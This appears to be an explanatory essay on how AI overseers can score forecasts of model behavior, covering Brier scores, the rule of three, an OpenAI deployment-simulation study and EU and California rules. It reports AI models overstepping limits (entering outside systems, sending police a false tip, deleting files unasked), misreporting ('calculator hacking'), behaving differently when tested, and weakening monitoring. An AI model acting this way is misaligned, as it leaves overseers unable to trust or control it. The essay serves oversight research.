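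Its September report is much less flattering. Anthropic withdrew its main claim, admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning, and criticized its own training decision. It also published the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could challenge its interpretation. It has since added monitors that can halt a test in progress, requirements for outside partners, and tests that give models impossible tasks. These measures may prevent harm even if the explanation of Mythos 5's reasoning is incomplete, just as terrain warnings made flying safer without settling why the crew at Cali had made its mistakes.

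The people affected by an incident are poorly placed to check the company's report of it. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three organizations whose systems Claude had entered, and neither had noticed. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip because the notification had gone to spam. Without the company's own search, the public might never have heard of these incidents.

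Independent evaluators can do more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Mythos 5's misconduct in its own tests and published a report on the same day as Anthropic's October assessment. An alarming action can have an innocent cause, such as conflicting instructions, so in other research AISI systematically changes features of a model's environment and measures how the rate of unsanctioned behavior changes.

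METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for at least eight weeks. It will have access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic said it was also discussing letting METR run the models. Running them would matter most for testing explanations, because a published record shows only what a model did, and an investigator has to run the model again to find out what would have stopped it.

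## How should overseers decide how much to trust their understanding?

Overseers can learn how much to trust an explanation by using it to predict the AI's behavior and scoring the predictions. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files without asking, and the safety team concludes that it took the words "clean up the project" as permission. The team should start by writing down what behavior this explanation rules out. If the wording was the cause, the agent should almost never delete files when asked only to list the unused ones.

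Each forecast needs a probability, such as a 90 percent chance that the agent will delete files in fewer than 3 of 30 runs with the new wording. If the team writes only that deletions "should become rarer", it can later count a drop from 20 runs to 18 as a success. Someone outside the team should keep the dated forecasts, since people tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

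The test cases should be ones the team did not use to form the explanation, such as other projects and other phrases. A colleague should choose them, because the team will tend to think of cases where it expects to be right. They should include some where the explanation predicts a deletion, such as a request to "tidy up this folder". Otherwise, if the agent rarely deletes anything, almost any explanation will look good.

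The team also needs a baseline, such as forecasts of the same cases by a second colleague who has read the record of the incident but not the explanation. The activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested failed a comparison of this kind. Another baseline is the usual rate of the behavior. If either baseline is as accurate as the team, the explanation hasn't improved the team's forecasts.

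Good test results justify trust only under conditions similar to those of the test. A team that tested an agent on short tasks in spare copies of a project has learned little about what the agent will do in a week-long task on a company's live servers.

Chan proposes in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that regulators test developers in much the same way. A developer submits a model with its test results, and the regulator writes new tests of the same general kind. The developer reads a detailed description of each test and must predict whether the model will succeed before running it. A developer that does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations, so its safety claims deserve less weight. Chan suggests comparing the developer's accuracy with that of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its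 size.

Predictions are most useful when tests can't cover everything the model will face, because they show whether the developer understands anything beyond the cases it has tried. Chan also asks whether a developer could skip the predictions and run more tests, which would be enough if the tests did cover everything.

### Scoring 20 forecasts

Suppose the team makes 20 forecasts with 90 percent confidence, and 14 come true. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, is

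(14 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.25.

The team would have scored the same by saying 50 percent every time. If it had said 70 percent, it would have scored

(14 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) / 20 = 0.21.

So the team did know something, but its overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. The overconfidence would also affect decisions. If the organization lets an agent act only when the team is at least 85 percent sure the action is safe, the team would approve all 20 actions and expect two to go wrong, but six would.

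Bad luck is unlikely to explain the result, since a team that is right 90 percent of the time would have only about a 1 percent chance of getting 14 or fewer out of 20 forecasts right. But 20 forecasts are too few to measure the team's accuracy precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 percent. The 70 percent figure comes from results the team has already seen, so the team should use it for the next 20 forecasts and check whether it holds.

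A team can do better still if it knows which of its forecasts to trust. Suppose it gives ten forecasts a 90 percent chance of coming true, and nine do, then gives another ten a 50 percent chance, and five do. It is again right about 14 out of 20, but its Brier score is 0.17. The team can let the agent act when the forecast is 90 percent and require human approval when it is 50 percent.

### What a clean record rules out

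Overseers need a different calculation for rare failures, because most tests end without one. If a failure has probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after n such trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

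| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

A team therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that a behavior occurs less than once in 100,000 requests. Even a model with a true failure rate of one in a million has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in that many trials. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the team needs roughly 470,000 trials to reach the same conclusion.

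The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the team notices every failure. If an AI grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Testing 300,000 rewordings of 100 requests may provide little more evidence than 100 trials.

A good explanation can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If the team knows that the failure happens only with one kind of request, which makes up 1 percent of use, it can test that kind alone. An overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is then 1 in 1,000 within that group, and about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a rate that high. But this conclusion depends on the explanation being right, so the team should use some of the trials it has saved to test the other 99 percent.

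### Forecasting a release from real conversations

OpenAI has tried a large-scale version of this procedure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and those rates became the forecasts. After the release, the same graders measured the rates in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

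The method predicted fairly well whether a type of misbehavior would become more or less common, without needing an explanation of why the model misbehaves. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 12 times. OpenAI's older tests, which use conversations that had provoked misbehavior in the past, got it right 7 times. Across all 27 comparable cases, the new method was right in 20 and the older tests in 16. These overall figures are closer to what an overseer could have counted on in advance, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more.

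The researchers had also predicted that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but no more accurate on average. Without this baseline, the method would look more impressive, because its forecasts across three releases had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates. Much of that correlation may exist only because some kinds of misbehavior are always more common than others.

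The worst miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 respond, in the simulated setting, to conversations from the period when it was in use. The largest errors remained, so the main cause was the simulation and not a change in what users were asking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main flaw in the simulation, and they can check this with the next release.

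Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They revised them on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later found that they had recorded the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of about 268, an error that had made their method look better. Because they had registered the forecasts and described each change, readers can see how much the corrections mattered. OpenAI says it has already used insights from the method in release decisions.

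The study also shows how hard it is to rule out unknown problems. For about 700,000 replies, the rule of three gives a limit of about 1 in 233,000. The researchers claimed only that they would have found any new kind of misbehavior that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. They were more cautious because they assumed their search would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 replies would appear about seven times on average in the sample, so their search could easily miss it.

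### What regulators ask for

A safety case could include a forecasting record like this one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should have to state and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, for example that they have considered all the serious threats and that the test tasks are good substitutes for real ones. It concludes that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well, and that regulators should require them to halt development when they can't justify them adequately. A record of using test results to accurately forecast behavior in real use would be direct evidence that the test tasks are good substitutes.

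The European Union's AI Act requires explanations in some places and predictions in others. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people significantly affected by certain high-risk AI systems have the right to an explanation of the system's role in a past decision and the decision's main elements. The European Commission's *Article 73* page covers serious incidents, which the provider must normally report within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and must inform the authorities before making changes to the system that could affect later study of the causes. This last rule is useful because investigators may need to rerun the original system to test an explanation.

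The European Commission's *Article 9* page contains the provision closest to the forecasting procedure. Developers must test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they can't choose the standard after seeing the results. But a developer can meet a threshold without predicting anything, so passing doesn't show that the developer understands the system. Article 14, as published by DATUREX, requires that human overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limits and detect unexpected performance. Scoring overseers' forecasts would be one way to check whether they can. According to ServisBOT, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

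Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the law by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and to list foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update their report. Listing these conditions is similar to writing down what an explanation rules out. Developers must also leave a safety margin for possible errors in their assessments, considering, for example, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". However, they may describe a risk as "moderate" instead of giving a number, which makes the estimate hard to score later. After a serious incident, they must provide a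 root cause analysis.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires less. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Incident reports must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, not the cause or a forecast of whether the incident will recur. The state can use these reports to learn of incidents quickly, but not to judge whether the developer understands them.

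### What a good record can miss

Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced alignment test results. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. It had much more trouble telling simulated conversations from real ones.

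Agents are harder to simulate realistically because their actions depend on files and websites that change. In a trial with about 120,000 internal coding sessions, another AI model simulated the agent's tools. A judge model given a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce, when the simulating model also had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access. A more capable model might still notice the difference.

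Comparing forecasts with real use gives overseers some protection even if a model notices that it is being tested. If it behaves better in tests, it will keep failing more often in real use than forecast. This works only for failures that someone detects, so a model that also hides its misbehavior from users and graders could keep a perfect record.

New models can also make an old record out of date. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends recording the distribution of a model's responses, both to ordinary prompts and to prompts altered in a particular way, and measuring it again when the model is in use. If the responses to ordinary prompts shift, the model's general behavior may have changed. If only the effect of the alteration shifts, the model may have become more or less sensitive to it, and an explanation that relied on that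 effect may no longer hold.

A forecasting method's track record can remain useful after any one model is replaced. OpenAI's simulations correctly predicted the direction of change for hateful content in all three releases the researchers checked, and got it wrong for sexual content in all three. With nine categories, some such streaks could be due to chance, but an overseer preparing for a fourth release would still have good reason to give the forecast for sexual content less weight.

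The hardest objection concerns disasters that have never happened. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* points out that it is unclear why skill at predicting a model's behavior on other tasks should carry over to the cases that matter most, such as a model turning against its developers. I think this is right, but it weakens the evidence from successful predictions more than the evidence from failed ones. If a team can't predict whether an agent will delete files, it has little basis for claiming to know whether the agent will ever resist shutdown. Predicting the deletions correctly is easier, and doesn't show that the team could also predict resistance to shutdown.

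Overseers can get more evidence by forecasting the steps that would lead to a disaster, such as probing a barrier or ignoring an order to stop, since these steps are more common than disasters. They can also test dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use and correct for this when they estimate the overall rate. Neither method would reveal a model that behaves perfectly until it expects to succeed in causing a disaster. Overseers would then have no failures to score, and they should not treat a good record on ordinary tasks as a substitute.

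Explanations also serve purposes that forecasts can't. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people need them to challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. Engineers need them to choose a repair. Before testing the repair, engineers should write down how much they expect the failure rate to fall, then measure the actual drop on the original failure and on related ones. Testing only one old failure could have made Anthropic's Opus 5 look more improved than it was.

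### When foresight stays poor

Some teams will follow this procedure and find that they still can't predict the system. Their safest response is to make their mistakes less costly. The harm to expect from a system is roughly

number of uses × failure rate × harm per failure.

An overseer who can't estimate how often an agent will fail can still reduce the harm per failure by narrowing the agent's permissions. An agent that can read files but not delete them can't repeat an earlier deletion, whatever caused it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened permissions and network access across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test.

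A slower rollout limits the number of uses. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* suggests giving access to vetted users first and expanding it gradually as monitoring results come in. The rule of three is a rough guide to the pace. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so another n uses should bring no more than about three failures on average. A developer that doubles the total number of uses after each stage without a failure keeps the likely number of failures small. If it goes straight from 1,000 failure-free uses to 10 million, it could see 30,000 failures. Doubling is still too fast if even one failure would be intolerable, or if failures take months to discover.

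Being able to stop a system helps only after someone notices a problem, and Anthropic took more than two months to find its model's false tip to the police. Overseers should therefore measure how long they take to detect a failure and shut the system down, and consider how much damage the system could do in that time. The shutdown also has to work without the model's cooperation, since two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring while doing routine work.

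Overseers can loosen these limits as their forecasts improve. The team with the file-deleting agent might block all deletions until the team's forecasts are more accurate than those of the colleague who had read only the incident record. The team could then allow deletions in folders with backups, and make new forecasts before allowing them in folders without backups.
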